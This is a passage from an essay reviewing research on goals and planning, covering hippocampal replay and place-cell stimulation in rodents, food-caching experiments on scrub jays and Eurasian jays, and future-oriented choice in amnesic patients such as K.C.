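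Place cells in the rat hippocampus seem to signal where a goal is. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells that fired more when the rat was heading in certain directions. Across many cells, these directions converged near the goal, and when the researchers moved the goal, the point of convergence moved toward the goal's new location. Rats may encode a goal's location separately from its value, however. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* reports that place cells did not reflect the value of the goals when rats had two to choose between.

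### Planning the next run or preserving the past

If a rat uses replay to plan, what it replays before a choice should affect that choice. It might replay the place it is about to visit, or replay a bad option and then avoid it. When the goal moves, replay should change about as quickly as the rat's behaviour does. If replay preserves memories instead, its content should depend on the rat's past experience of each place, such as how often it has found food there and how long ago it last visited. What the rat has just replayed would then not help predict its next move.

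These accounts are hard to tell apart when the rat's next destination is also a place where it has often been rewarded, as the home well was in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) describes a task designed to separate the two.

The maze had a central area and eight arms, only one of which supplied a large reward at any time. A rat had to search for that arm and then keep going back to it. After 4 to 15 rewards, the goal moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again. On every trial, the rat first visited a home port and then had to keep its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds. These pauses gave it plenty of time for replay before it chose an arm.

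Before a choice, most replays that showed an arm showed one other than the arm the rat was about to enter. While the four rats were searching for a new goal, about 20 per cent of these replays showed the previous goal, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance, even though the rats no longer found food there and were not about to visit it. Replays slightly favoured the arm about to be entered in some rats but not in others, and they showed the arm just visited less often than chance. Even after a rat had found the new goal and was returning to it reliably, its replays still favoured the old goal most strongly. This preference lasted through at least two more changes of goal, although the rats stopped tending to visit the old arm within a few trials.

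If a rat needs to replay the correct arm in order to choose it, it should replay that arm less often before errors. But rats replayed the current goal no less often before errors than before correct choices. Two rats replayed the arm they were about to enter equally often before correct choices and errors, and the other two replayed it more often before errors. A statistical model trained to tell correct trials from errors using the number of replays of each kind did little better than guessing. Replaying the previous goal also did not make a rat more or less likely to go there.

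Gillespie and colleagues offer another explanation for Pfeiffer and Foster's result. In their own rats, replay of the current goal increased as the rat collected rewards there, and replay consistently favoured the goal only after at least five rewards. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats may have replayed the home well because it had so often given them chocolate. The effect was already present in the first 19 trials, but this does little to rule out the explanation, since a rat would have had many rewards at the home well by the end of them. Gillespie and colleagues add that a bias against replaying the path just taken would make the future path look favoured by comparison.

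One of Pfeiffer and Foster's findings is harder to explain by the number of rewards a rat has had at the home well. Their rats sometimes went elsewhere when they should have gone home. Before these trips, the sequences still matched the path the rat was about to take, and they showed the home well less than before trips home. The number of past rewards can't fall from one trip to the next, so something about the coming trip, or whatever state of the rat led to it, seems to have affected the sequences as well.

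Replay may also matter more when a rat has to work out a route. The rats in the eight-arm maze knew it thoroughly and could reach any arm from the centre, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to cross open ground between new combinations of wells. Research on people supports a similar distinction. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the result of a choice, they showed more replay of paths they had visited less often recently. Similarly, *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* reports that rats' replays at the start of a maze predicted their next choice in only one of three periods of the experiment.

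More recent work also supports the idea that replay affects behaviour over a longer time. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, compared four models of how rats learned a maze over several days. In the best model, rats preferentially replay events whose rewards differed from what they had expected. Replay after one session changes what a rat has learned by the next in this model, so it can affect which target the rat pursues without selecting the next run. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* goes further, with a model that reproduces many findings about replay without assuming that it serves to improve decisions. The paper allows that other parts of the brain might sometimes use a replay to make a decision.

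Gillespie and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a well-trained rat can choose a remembered arm without first replaying the way there, but they do not rule out a hippocampal contribution to the choice. In *Hippocampal Replay* (Simons Foundation, 2021), Loren Frank, the study's senior author, said that his team saw no contribution of replay to behaviour on "the immediate trial-by-trial timescale" in these tasks. He and his colleagues suggest that replay keeps the rat's knowledge of places accurate, and that the rat may later use this knowledge through the forward sweeps during theta.

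### Interrupting the ripples

Recordings alone cannot show whether replay guides the rat, so researchers have also tried to prevent it. A computer detects the start of a ripple and triggers a brief electrical pulse that cuts the ripple short. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav, Frank and colleagues did this to awake rats. According to Pfeiffer and Foster's summary, it impaired working memory but not reference memory. Working memory here means memory for what changes from trial to trial, such as which arm the rat has just left, while reference memory is for what stays the same, such as a fixed location of food.

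Ripples in an awake rat therefore contribute to some behaviour that depends on memory. But the pulse interrupts a ripple regardless of which path the cells are replaying, so the experiment does not show that the rat was using a replay of its target. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the interruptions impaired rats that were still learning. These rats might have failed to store an accurate memory of the task, rather than failed to use it before each choice.

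Interrupting ripples after learning avoids some of this ambiguity, because the rat has no choice to make at the time. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema in rats* describes four rats that had learned one set of associations and could then learn new ones unusually quickly. Interrupting their ripples during sleep and rest after they encountered the new associations interfered with this fast learning. The interruption must therefore have disrupted how the rats stored or reorganised what they had learned.

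Preventing ripples may not prevent replay. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that some replays in rats occurred without ripples. Whether a replay came with a ripple depended on which part of the arena the cells represented, not on where the rat was. They propose that ripples mark a subset of replays connected with learning or novelty. If so, a rat whose ripples are interrupted may still replay paths to its goal, and normal performance would not show that it doesn't need replay.

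Animals may not need the hippocampus to reach some remembered goals. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a goal that stays in one place even when the hippocampus is not working. Reaching a goal that moves daily, like Pfeiffer and Foster's home well, may depend more on the hippocampus.

### Making a mouse act as if it had arrived

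A better test would be to create the activity for a particular place and see what the animal does. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. They held each mouse's head in place while it turned a wheel to move along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, the mouse had to stop between about 160 and 179 centimetres, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times anywhere else, the trial ended.

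The hippocampal cells of these mice contained one protein that glowed when a cell was active and another that made the cell fire in response to light. The researchers identified the cells with place fields in the reward zone. Then, each time the mouse reached the 105-centimetre point, they activated some of these cells with a laser for about a second. On average only 15 of the targeted cells responded, but the mice licked more at that point than they had before, as though they were already in the reward zone. Licking there did not increase when the researchers activated cells with fields near the start of the track, or when they activated a larger number of cells with no place field, so the mice were not simply reacting to extra activity in the hippocampus.

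The researchers could not completely separate these place cells from rare cells that respond to reward itself, but they estimate that they activated only one or two reward cells per session. They probably also activated some cells outside the layer they could see. The controls still make it likely that the place the cells signalled mattered.

Robinson and colleagues showed that place-cell activity can cause behaviour that a mouse has learned to perform in a particular place, but not that a mouse uses this activity to head somewhere else. In the control loop, they seem to have changed the mouse's estimate of its current state and left the target alone, like someone warming a thermostat's sensor with a hand. The laser experiment on flies changed the target instead. The licking might even be a habit triggered by reward-zone activity, in which case the mouse would not need to remember the sugar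 water.

When a mouse reached 105 centimetres, activating its cells for the start of the track made it run past the reward zone more often than activating its reward-zone cells did. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the laser set the mouse's estimate of its position back to an earlier point, so that it made the same kind of mistake as a homing ant that someone has moved. If the estimate dropped from 105 centimetres to 35, a mouse that wanted to stop at 170 would run another 135 centimetres and reach 240, beyond the end of the track. The scenery would normally correct the mouse's error before then, but apparently not always completely.

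The overshooting fits the idea that the mouse was comparing its estimated position with a remembered one. But activating place cells also suppressed other place cells, so the usual signal to stop may have been too weak. Researchers could test whether place cells set the target by giving a mouse a choice of several destinations, activating the cells for one of them before it set off, and seeing whether it went there.

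Robinson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gave an animal a new place to seek. Whenever a chosen place cell fired while the animal slept, the experimenters stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that produces reward when stimulated. After waking, the animal was more likely to visit that cell's place field. The stimulation probably also rewarded other brain activity that coincided with the cell's firing, so the place cell may not have been the only cause. But the animal was asleep and not in that place when it was rewarded, so pairing reward with activity associated with an absent place was enough to lead the animal there later.

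## Whether scrub jays store food for a hunger they do not yet feel

A scrub jay given nuts one evening eats some and hides others, mostly in a room where it has gone without breakfast. It may be storing food for the next morning, when it expects to be hungry there. Or it may simply tend to put food where it has not found any, which would require it to remember the room but not to anticipate the morning.

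The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set out in 1997, is that only humans can act for a need they do not currently have. Other animals do things that benefit them later, such as flying south before their food runs out, but according to the hypothesis, either an inherited routine or a present need makes them do so.

Acting for a future need is harder than finding something hidden. When a hungry jay digs up a nut it buried last week, the nut exists and the jay already wants it, so the jay only has to remember where it is. But a full jay that stores a nut for breakfast is putting food in a room that has none yet, and it does not feel the hunger that would make it want food there. Plato's thirsty man already felt his thirst and needed memory only for what would relieve it. In a feedback loop, a full jay has no error to correct unless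 it compares its target with a forecast of its state tomorrow.

Many impressive feats therefore do not test the hypothesis. *Why might animals remember?* describes chimpanzees and orangutans that chose tools they could use later in another room to get a reward, sometimes over an immediate one. But the apes presumably already wanted the later reward when they chose the tools.

### A room with no breakfast

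In 2007 Caroline Raby and her colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested eight scrub jays in a cage with two side rooms. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On each of six days, a jay spent the first two hours in one of the side rooms. One room always had food during those hours and the other never did. For the rest of the day the jay could eat freely. The food was powder, which jays cannot hide, so the birds had no chance to learn from storing it.

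On the sixth evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays whole pine nuts and let them into both rooms. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, the jays stored an average of 16.3 nuts in the no-breakfast room and 5.4 in the other. If they had no preference, a difference this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

Raby's second experiment tested whether the jays had stored more food in one room only because they associated it with hunger. Hunger encourages jays to store food, so if entering that room made them hungry again, they might have stored more there without any thought of the next day. This time the jays got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and kibble, a dry pet food, in the other. When they could store both foods, they put more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. Neither room should have made them hungrier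 in general, so an association with hunger does not explain the result.

A more specific association might explain the result. A jay that has eaten nothing but peanuts in a room for two hours may be tired of peanuts and want kibble. If entering the room revives that preference, the jay will store kibble there because it wants kibble now. The second experiment does not exclude this possibility.

### Evening out the supply

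Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* reported that the psychologist Sara Shettleworth considered Raby's tests the first to meet the definition of planning in animals. She later suggested a simpler explanation, that jays tend to store in each place a food they do not associate with it, which spreads their supplies more evenly. If a thief took all the peanuts from one place, the jay would still have peanuts elsewhere. Amodio and colleagues cite a field study in which American crows never hid walnuts near the trees they took them from, and carried them up to two kilometres away.

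Amodio and colleagues call this the *compensatory caching hypothesis* ("caching" means storing food) and propose a mechanism for it. The jay gives each place a weight for each food, and is more likely to store the food where its weight is higher. All the weights start equal. Whenever the jay finds peanuts in a room, the weight for peanuts in that room falls, so the jay is more likely to store peanuts elsewhere later.

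A tendency to spread food evenly would produce both of Raby's results. Testing each bird only once does not rule this out, because the jay would not have to learn that spreading food is beneficial. It would have to remember which foods it found where, but its goal would be an even spread of food. It would benefit by having breakfast the next morning, without needing to have that as a goal.

### Storing food the jay is tired of

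Raby and her colleagues did not vary the jays' appetites on the evening of the test, and researchers still disagreed about whether the birds were acting on a present desire. In another 2007 study, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton therefore controlled what the birds wanted.

*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) summarises the experiment. Before storing peanuts and kibble, a jay ate its fill of one of them, and before recovering its stores, it ate its fill of the other. A jay that ate peanuts first would prefer kibble when storing, but by the time it recovered its stores it would be tired of kibble and want peanuts. It would therefore store kibble if it followed its present appetite, and peanuts if it provided for its later one.

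On the first trial, the jays stored less of the food they had just eaten. Even an excellent planner might have done this, since the birds could not yet know what they would eat before recovering their caches. On the second and third trials, they switched to storing the food they would want later.

Although a tendency to spread food around does not explain the switch, learning from the first recovery might. Amodio and colleagues call this explanation the *mnemonic association hypothesis*. When the jay digs up a peanut and enjoys it, it remembers having hidden the peanut there, and the enjoyment strengthens its tendency to hide peanuts there again. On the next trial it hides peanuts because hiding them worked before, so it doesn't have to consider what it will want later.

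Correia's experiment does not exclude this explanation, but Raby's experiments do, because her jays stored food only once and never recovered any before the test. The timing of the switch also cannot show whether the jays were planning, since a planning jay might also need the first recovery to learn what each food is worth when it is tired of the other, as rats apparently do in incentive learning.

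Amodio and colleagues point out that the two simpler hypotheses can together explain all the published results, although neither can do so alone. Planning has the advantage of being a single explanation, but the two alternatives are compatible, and a bird that depends on stored food could easily have both a tendency to spread it and an ability to learn from digging it up. Such learning is also fairly sophisticated, because the jay must connect a meal with something it did much earlier.

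*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* summarises a different objection, from Suddendorf and Corballis, that Correia's jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. This seems to contradict Thom and Clayton's account, but both could be right if the jays changed their proportions mainly by storing less of one food. For example, a jay that went from storing 2 peanuts and 8 pieces of kibble to storing 2 peanuts and 1 piece would have raised the share of peanuts from 20 to 67 per cent without storing more of them. It would have learned to avoid storing a food that disappointed it at recovery, which is weaker evidence that it was providing for a future desire.

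In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, Cheke and Clayton (2011) presented their experiment on another food-storing species as an answer to critics of the earlier work. They reported that the birds could provide appropriately for two different future desires despite a conflicting desire at the time. A general change in appetite would not produce two different choices. Amodio and colleagues note, however, that these jays also stored and recovered food more than once, so they too could have repeated whatever worked the first time.

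Raby's experiments kept the jays from learning from recovery but did not separate present from future appetite, whereas the other two separated the appetites but let the jays learn from recovery. A more convincing experiment would do both, by teaching jays in advance what they would eat before recovery and then giving them a single chance to store food while full of the kind they would later want.

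### An urge to store

Jays store food compulsively, and will even store stones if they have nothing suitable. de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) found that scrub jays with no choice of where to store food kept storing it even though they never got a reward at recovery. Thom and Clayton attribute this persistence to a drive to store that is separate from the drive to eat. So when a full jay hides a nut, that alone is no evidence that it expects to be hungry.

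An instinct of this kind explains why jays store food but not why they choose one place or food over another. When de Kort's jays could store food in two places, only one of which later rewarded them, they soon learned to use that one. In another test, the researchers always moved the jays' stores to a place the birds had not used. When the jays next had food to store, they put it where they had been finding their stores.

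Compensatory caching does not easily explain that last result, because a jay that evens out its supplies should avoid storing food where it keeps finding food. The idea that jays simply repeat rewarded acts of storing does not easily explain it either, since they had not been storing food there. But the jays might have expected to find food there again, or have been drawn to a place they associated with food, and neither explanation requires them to anticipate a need.

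Similarly, Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that jays store less of a food if it has consistently spoiled or been stolen by the time the birds return. The researchers argue that the delay between storing and recovery is too long for the bad outcome to punish storing directly. If so, storing is not a fixed routine. But ruling out a rigid instinct does not establish planning, because an inherited urge to store can coexist with learning about where and what to store, and an inherited tendency to spread food would itself be a specialised instinct that uses memory.

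In Thom and Clayton's experiments, scrub jays showed no sign of taking account of how soon they could recover their food. Eight jays could store mealworms in three trays, which the experimenters returned after 1, 25 and 49 hours. The jays stored about as many worms in the tray returned last as in the one returned first, even though mealworms spoil quickly. In a second experiment, 11 jays had a single tray and 20 worms. They stored an average of 5.2 worms when the tray came back after seven minutes and 5.0 when it came back after 26 hours. The birds may not have learned when each tray would return, so these results do not show that they cannot plan. But the results do suggest that jays can store food without estimating when they will eat it.

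### Jays that did not prepare for breakfast

The breakfast procedure produced the opposite of Raby's result in Canada jays. *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) reports that the birds stored food where it was usually available, which neither planning nor compensatory caching predicts. Canada jays survive northern winters on stored food, so they are unlikely to have failed because they store food poorly. In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that they choose conifers as storage sites, hide food from potential thieves and adjust the mix of nutrients they store. They failed only to prepare for a short-term shortage. Perhaps a bird that stores food in autumn for the winter has little need to prepare for the next morning. If so, the scrub jays' success would look more like a specialised storing habit than a general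 ability to foresee needs.

Amodio and colleagues changed Raby's procedure so that planning and compensatory caching would lead to different choices. They gave Eurasian jays access to three rooms in rotation, one a day for nine days, with food on alternate days. Birds that began with food had this schedule:

| Room | Experience on each visit | Visits with food | What the pattern predicts next |
|---|---|---|---|
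| First | Day 1 food, day 4 none, day 7 food | 2 of 3 | Day 10, none |
| Second | Day 2 none, day 5 food, day 8 none | 1 of 3 | Day 11, food |
| Third | Day 3 food, day 6 none, day 9 food | 2 of 3 | Day 12, none |

On the ninth day, the jays could store nuts in all three rooms. A jay that evened out its supplies would favour the second room, where it had found food least often. A jay that expected the pattern to continue would favour the first room, or the first and third, because it would expect no food on its next visit there. Birds that began with an empty bowl had the reverse pattern.

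The three birds on the schedule above did neither. One stored 9, 8 and 8 nuts in the three rooms, and the others spread theirs just as evenly. The three birds on the reverse schedule leaned toward compensatory caching. Amodio and colleagues used the results from all six birds to calculate the probability of each of several models. The probability was 0.72 for a model in which the room made no difference, 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. An earlier version with two foods also supported neither hypothesis, though one of its six birds stored nothing and another stored a single item.

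With six birds and one test each, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. They were also harder than Raby's, because her rooms never changed and her jays spent two hours at a time in them rather than 15 minutes. The failure therefore casts little doubt on what her scrub jays did, but it does not help decide between planning and compensatory caching. Amodio and colleagues recommend repeating both studies before trying to explain the difference, which seems right given that the original result came from eight birds.

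### Remembering a room and remembering a morning

Even if a jay stores food because of what it expects, it may not be thinking about tomorrow as a particular time. Hoerl and McCormack (2018) argue in *Thinking in and about time* that animals have only a *temporal updating* system, which maintains a model of how the world is and changes it as new information comes in. In their view, animals lack a *temporal reasoning* system, which represents different times and how they are related.

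On their view, a jay could remember that one room has no food, and use this in the evening, without representing either the mornings it spent there or the morning to come. Raby's procedure cannot rule this out, because the jays never got breakfast in one of the rooms. Following Amodio's schedule would have been better evidence, since a jay could not do so by labelling each room as having food or not, but the jays showed no sign of following it.

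One reply is that jays do keep track of time. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, describe experiments in which scrub jays stored insect larvae, which spoil, and nuts, which keep. When the birds came back, they chose which food to search for based on how long ago they had stored it. They could do this even when two memories involved the same food and place and differed only in when the birds had stored it. They could also use what they learned after storing the food, such as a change in how fast it spoils, so they had not simply decided in advance where to search.

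This is good evidence that a jay remembers more than the state of the world as it last saw it. But a memory could carry information about its age without the bird representing a past time, much as faded ink shows roughly how old a letter is. *Remembering the “when”* shows that fairly simple memory networks can do this. In simulations with about 20,000 acts of storing, three kinds of food and 1,000 places, the networks kept track of what was where and how long it had been there. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) combines a memory of this kind with hunger and learning from reward, as an alternative to the idea that jays travel mentally in time. Such models show that these mechanisms could be enough, but they don't show that jays use them.

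The idea of mental time travel connects planning with episodic memory. Suddendorf and Corballis, in *The evolution of foresight*, regard episodic memory as the most flexible kind for anticipating the future. Raby and her colleagues thought that if remembering past episodes and planning depend on common processes, birds that can do one should be able to do the other. Suddendorf and Busby, in *Mental time travel in animals?*, caution that knowing what happened, where and when is not convincing evidence of mental time travel, since people know where and when they were born without remembering it.

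Davies and Clayton accept that it may be impossible to tell whether a jay consciously relives anything, so they call the memory measured in the experiments *episodic-like*. The evidence for it comes from few birds. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, only four of 11 jays completed the training and took part in both tests.

A jay could prepare breakfast without reliving any past event. It would have to remember that one room had no food in the morning, expect to be there again, and know that it gets hungry without breakfast and that a nut stays where it is hidden. It could have learned each of these things over several occasions without remembering any particular occasion, just as someone who knows that the canteen closes on Fridays can pack a lunch without recalling a specific Friday when they went hungry. Studying people who have lost their episodic memory is a more direct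 way to find out whether planning depends on it.

A jay that remembered only that one room had no food could use that memory to spread its supplies, but to plan, it would also have to connect the room with a future time when it will be there and hungry. Experimenters could test for that connection by adding a second room without food, where the jays spent time only after a full breakfast. Compensatory caching predicts that the jays would store equal amounts in both rooms, whereas jays preparing for hunger should store more in the room where they had gone hungry, because they would need the food there.

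## Planning for the future without memory of the past in amnesia

A man known as K.C. could not recall anything that had ever happened to him, and when a psychologist asked what he would be doing the next day, his mind went blank. Yet when researchers offered him a choice between some money now and more money later, he chose much as other people do. He could put a value on a reward years away without being able to picture himself receiving it. Choosing is only one part of planning, though, and he may have been unable to do other parts.

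K.C. was 30 when he injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* describes near-complete loss of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, along with damage to several other regions. He lost episodic memory of his entire life and had great trouble learning anything new, but he kept his intelligence and most of his general knowledge from before the accident. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports that he knew when he was born, that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. He could put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order, and he no longer knew about four of the five he misplaced.

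Endel Tulving, who proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, published an interview with the amnesic patient K.C. in 1985. When asked about tomorrow, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He could repeat the question, so he hadn't forgotten it. He described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess", and compared it to looking for a chair in an empty room. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports a similarly empty answer from another amnesic patient, H.M., who said in 1992 that he expected to do "whatever is beneficial".

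Many researchers concluded that people with this kind of amnesia live in a permanent present. If people use episodic memory to imagine their own future, and must imagine the future to care about it, then someone without episodic memory should not pursue distant goals. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, for example, suggested that imagining the future evolved partly because it makes people more willing to wait. K.C.'s interview supports the link between remembering and imagining, but it doesn't show that he had stopped caring about what happened to him later.

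### Money now or money later

Most people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which psychologists call *discounting*. Suppose someone can have $1,000 now or $2,000 in a year, and chooses to wait. The experimenter raises the immediate offer to $1,500, and the person takes it. The experimenter then lowers the offer to $1,250 and keeps adjusting it, each time by half as much as before. If the offers settle near $1,300, then $2,000 in a year is worth about $1,300 to that person now, and the delay has removed 35 per cent of its value.

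*Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) compared K.C. with 18 healthy men on choices like these, with later rewards of $100 or $2,000 and delays from a week to ten years. Shayna Rosenbaum, the study's senior author, described two predictions to YFile, York University's news service. Someone who couldn't imagine the future might always take the money now, or might ignore the delay and always wait for the larger sum. K.C. did neither, and he discounted later rewards at a rate within the healthy men's range.

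In her doctoral dissertation, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) tested K.C. and five other patients on imagining and choosing. In the imagining test, each patient saw a single word, such as "lemon", and had five minutes to describe an event that might happen to them in the next five years. Kwan counted the details specific to that event. The table gives each patient's scores in standard deviations from the average for healthy controls. Negative scores mean fewer details for imagining and steeper discounting for choosing.

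| Patient | Cause of amnesia | Imagining the future | Choosing, $100 | Choosing, $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | Head injury | −2.68 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| D.A. | Encephalitis | −1.65 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| D.G. | Cardiac arrest | −2.46 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| L.D. | Brain surgery for epilepsy | −0.89 | −0.57 | 0.69 |
| B.L. | Electrocution and cardiac arrest | −1.43 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| S.N. | Stroke | −2.07 | −0.66 | −0.35 |

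K.C. had the worst score for imagining, but his discounting was almost exactly average for $100 and slightly shallower than average for $2,000. He could not explain his choices beyond a "gut feeling". When Kwan asked what he would do with the money, he said he supposed he would "put it in the bank". She considers whether patients used a rigid rule, such as refusing any offer below a certain amount. But a rule that ignored the delay would not explain K.C.'s results, because he valued a reward less the further away it was.

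K.C.'s attitudes also suggested that he did not live for the moment. Craver and colleagues report that on a questionnaire about time, he scored in the lowest one per cent for pursuing present pleasure and much higher for concern with the future. They also argue that his decisions were sensitive to regret he might feel later. Like most people, he gave extra weight to an option when it was certain, and one explanation is that people dread regretting that they turned down a sure thing. This is weaker evidence than the discounting, because K.C. may have anticipated regret without imagining it, or certainty may be attractive for some other reason.

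### Three jobs for memory

Suppose a woman decides to visit her sister next month. Memory might help her in three ways. It might specify the goal, so that she aims to visit her sister rather than do something else. It might keep the intention until the day she has to buy a ticket. And it might let her picture the visit vividly enough to want to make the effort.

K.C. could not picture future events, but he had no difficulty choosing between money now and money in ten years, so he did not need to picture a reward to value it. The task did not test other parts of planning, because the screen specified both rewards and he never had to remember to do anything later.

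### Picturing the outcome

In 2007 Demis Hassabis and his colleagues asked patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. *From memory to prospection* reports that some patients could imagine only the sky, while healthy people described detailed scenes. According to *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, the patients' main problem was that they could not fit what they imagined into a coherent space.

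This suggests that the patients had lost the ability to build a scene rather than a sense of the future, since an imagined beach need not be in the future. K.C. also had trouble telling fairy tales, which Kwan et al. point out are neither personal nor about the future. He could recognise the correct details of a familiar story but had difficulty making a rich, connected narrative from them. Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* distinguishes difficulty in producing details from difficulty in binding them in space and time.

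Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) report in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* that one of the patients with hippocampal damage, P01, could imagine scenes normally despite dense amnesia. He had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, but the remaining tissue was active in brain scans and may have been enough for imagining scenes. A severe loss of memory for past events therefore does not always mean an equal loss of imagination.

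Picturing the future may still help people wait, even if they can value a reward without it. Healthy people discount less steeply when they think of something they expect to be doing when the reward would arrive. Kwan tried this with the same six patients. She asked each one to name personal events expected at the seven delays, such as an appointment or an anniversary, and showed the relevant event above the choices. The prompts had little effect on K.C., who fell at about the 5th percentile of controls. But they had a larger than average effect on D.G., whose ability to imagine the future was nearly as poor. Some healthy controls became less willing to wait, so K.C.'s weak response is not clearly a result of his amnesia.

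Palombo and colleagues found in 2015 that prompts did not reduce discounting in another group of amnesic patients. Their instructions were more demanding than Kwan's, because patients had to imagine spending a particular sum in a particular setting, such as a theatre. Kwan suggests that her patients could respond to the general idea of a granddaughter's birthday without imagining the party in detail. If so, people can sometimes find a later reward more attractive when they know roughly what they will be doing, even if they don't picture it vividly.

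### Coming up with a goal

An inability to picture tomorrow would not fully explain why K.C.'s answer about it was so empty. He didn't need to picture a table or a plate to know that he would eat breakfast and say so. He seems to have had trouble coming up with anything to picture.

The other patients also struggled more than controls when Kwan asked them for future events to use as prompts, and she let everyone consult calendars and electronic devices. S.N.'s mother had to supply several of his. Kwan later gave all the patients except K.C. the imagining test with personal events as prompts instead of single words. Three of the five then described the future in more detail relative to controls. L.D. improved from 0.89 standard deviations below average to 0.31 above it, B.L. and S.N. improved by less, and D.A. and D.G. hardly changed. So at least some of the original difficulty must have been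 in finding a suitable event, though the two tests used different control groups.

People with amnesia can still think about alternatives to what happened. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients with damage to both hippocampi to work out how events might have turned out differently. The patients did about as well as controls at adding, removing and reordering elements of a complex episode to reach a plausible alternative. However, they had an episode to start from, whereas K.C. had none when Tulving asked him about tomorrow.

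These patients could therefore represent an absent goal when someone supplied it or when general knowledge was enough. K.C. did not need to remember a particular payday to know that $2,000 is worth having. But he would have needed to remember the loan, or be told about it, to want to return a book that a friend had lent him that morning.

### Holding on to an intention

Remembering to carry out an intention is called *prospective memory*. An ordinary choice about money does not require it, because both options are in view and the decision takes seconds. A better test would be to give someone a letter, ask him to post it when a timer rings in half an hour, and keep him busy until then. When the timer rang, he would have to remember both that he had something to do and what it was.

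K.C. could keep Tulving's question in mind for 15 seconds, so he could presumably keep an intention that long if nothing interrupted him. Indirect evidence suggests that patients with amnesia would have trouble keeping one for longer. When patients returned to Kwan about a year after the first imagining test, they could not recall having taken part. L.D. had difficulty remembering recent conversations, and S.N. repeated questions during testing. Their impairments prevented all six patients from sustaining full-time work, although work requires much more than remembering intentions.

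This kind of amnesia probably damages planning most by making it hard to hold an intention. A patient may understand why he should see a doctor on Thursday and agree to go, but by lunchtime have forgotten agreeing. He might still get to the appointment if he has a habit of going to the clinic every Thursday, or if seeing his coat by the door prompts him to set off. But he could not rely on recalling his decision.

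A calendar can do this job instead, specifying the target and keeping it until the right day, as the dial does for a thermostat, provided the patient remembers to check it or does so by habit. The patient then needs only to read the entry and understand why it matters. This would explain how someone can lose most of his ability to carry plans through a day and still make sensible decisions when the options are in front of him.

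### Waiting for a reward that arrives

No one in these experiments, including K.C., received the money. Kwan cites several studies in which healthy people discounted real and hypothetical money at similar rates. Amnesic patients may differ, because they can answer hypothetical questions using what they already know about money but may be unable to learn from rewards and delays as they experience them.

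In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) tested how seven amnesic patients and 16 controls weighed immediate rewards against delayed ones. In each trial, participants could see a photograph immediately with black lines covering part of it, or wait 1 to 25 seconds to see all of it. The computer adjusted how much the lines covered until the two options were about equally attractive. Participants also chose between hypothetical sums of money.

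The patients chose normally with the hypothetical money but not with the photographs. As the waits became longer, they kept choosing to wait, while controls increasingly settled for the partly covered picture. The researchers included trials with an obviously better option and required participants to get most of them right, so the patients had not simply misunderstood the task. Patt and colleagues suggest that people need the hippocampus to combine their experience of a delay and a reward, and to draw on it in later choices. A patient might well agree to another 20-second wait if they could not recall how tedious the last one had been.

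This finding limits what we can conclude from K.C.'s results, but it doesn't restore the claim that amnesic people are trapped in the present. These patients were too patient, which is the opposite of what that claim predicts. The longest wait was also only 25 seconds, so we can infer little from it about saving for ten years.

A study with so few patients may also miss a real difference. Patt and colleagues calculated that theirs could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.3 standard deviations. K.C.'s scores were so close to average that they are hard to explain as a missed impairment, but they came from one man with damage well beyond the hippocampus.

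### Knowledge from before the injury

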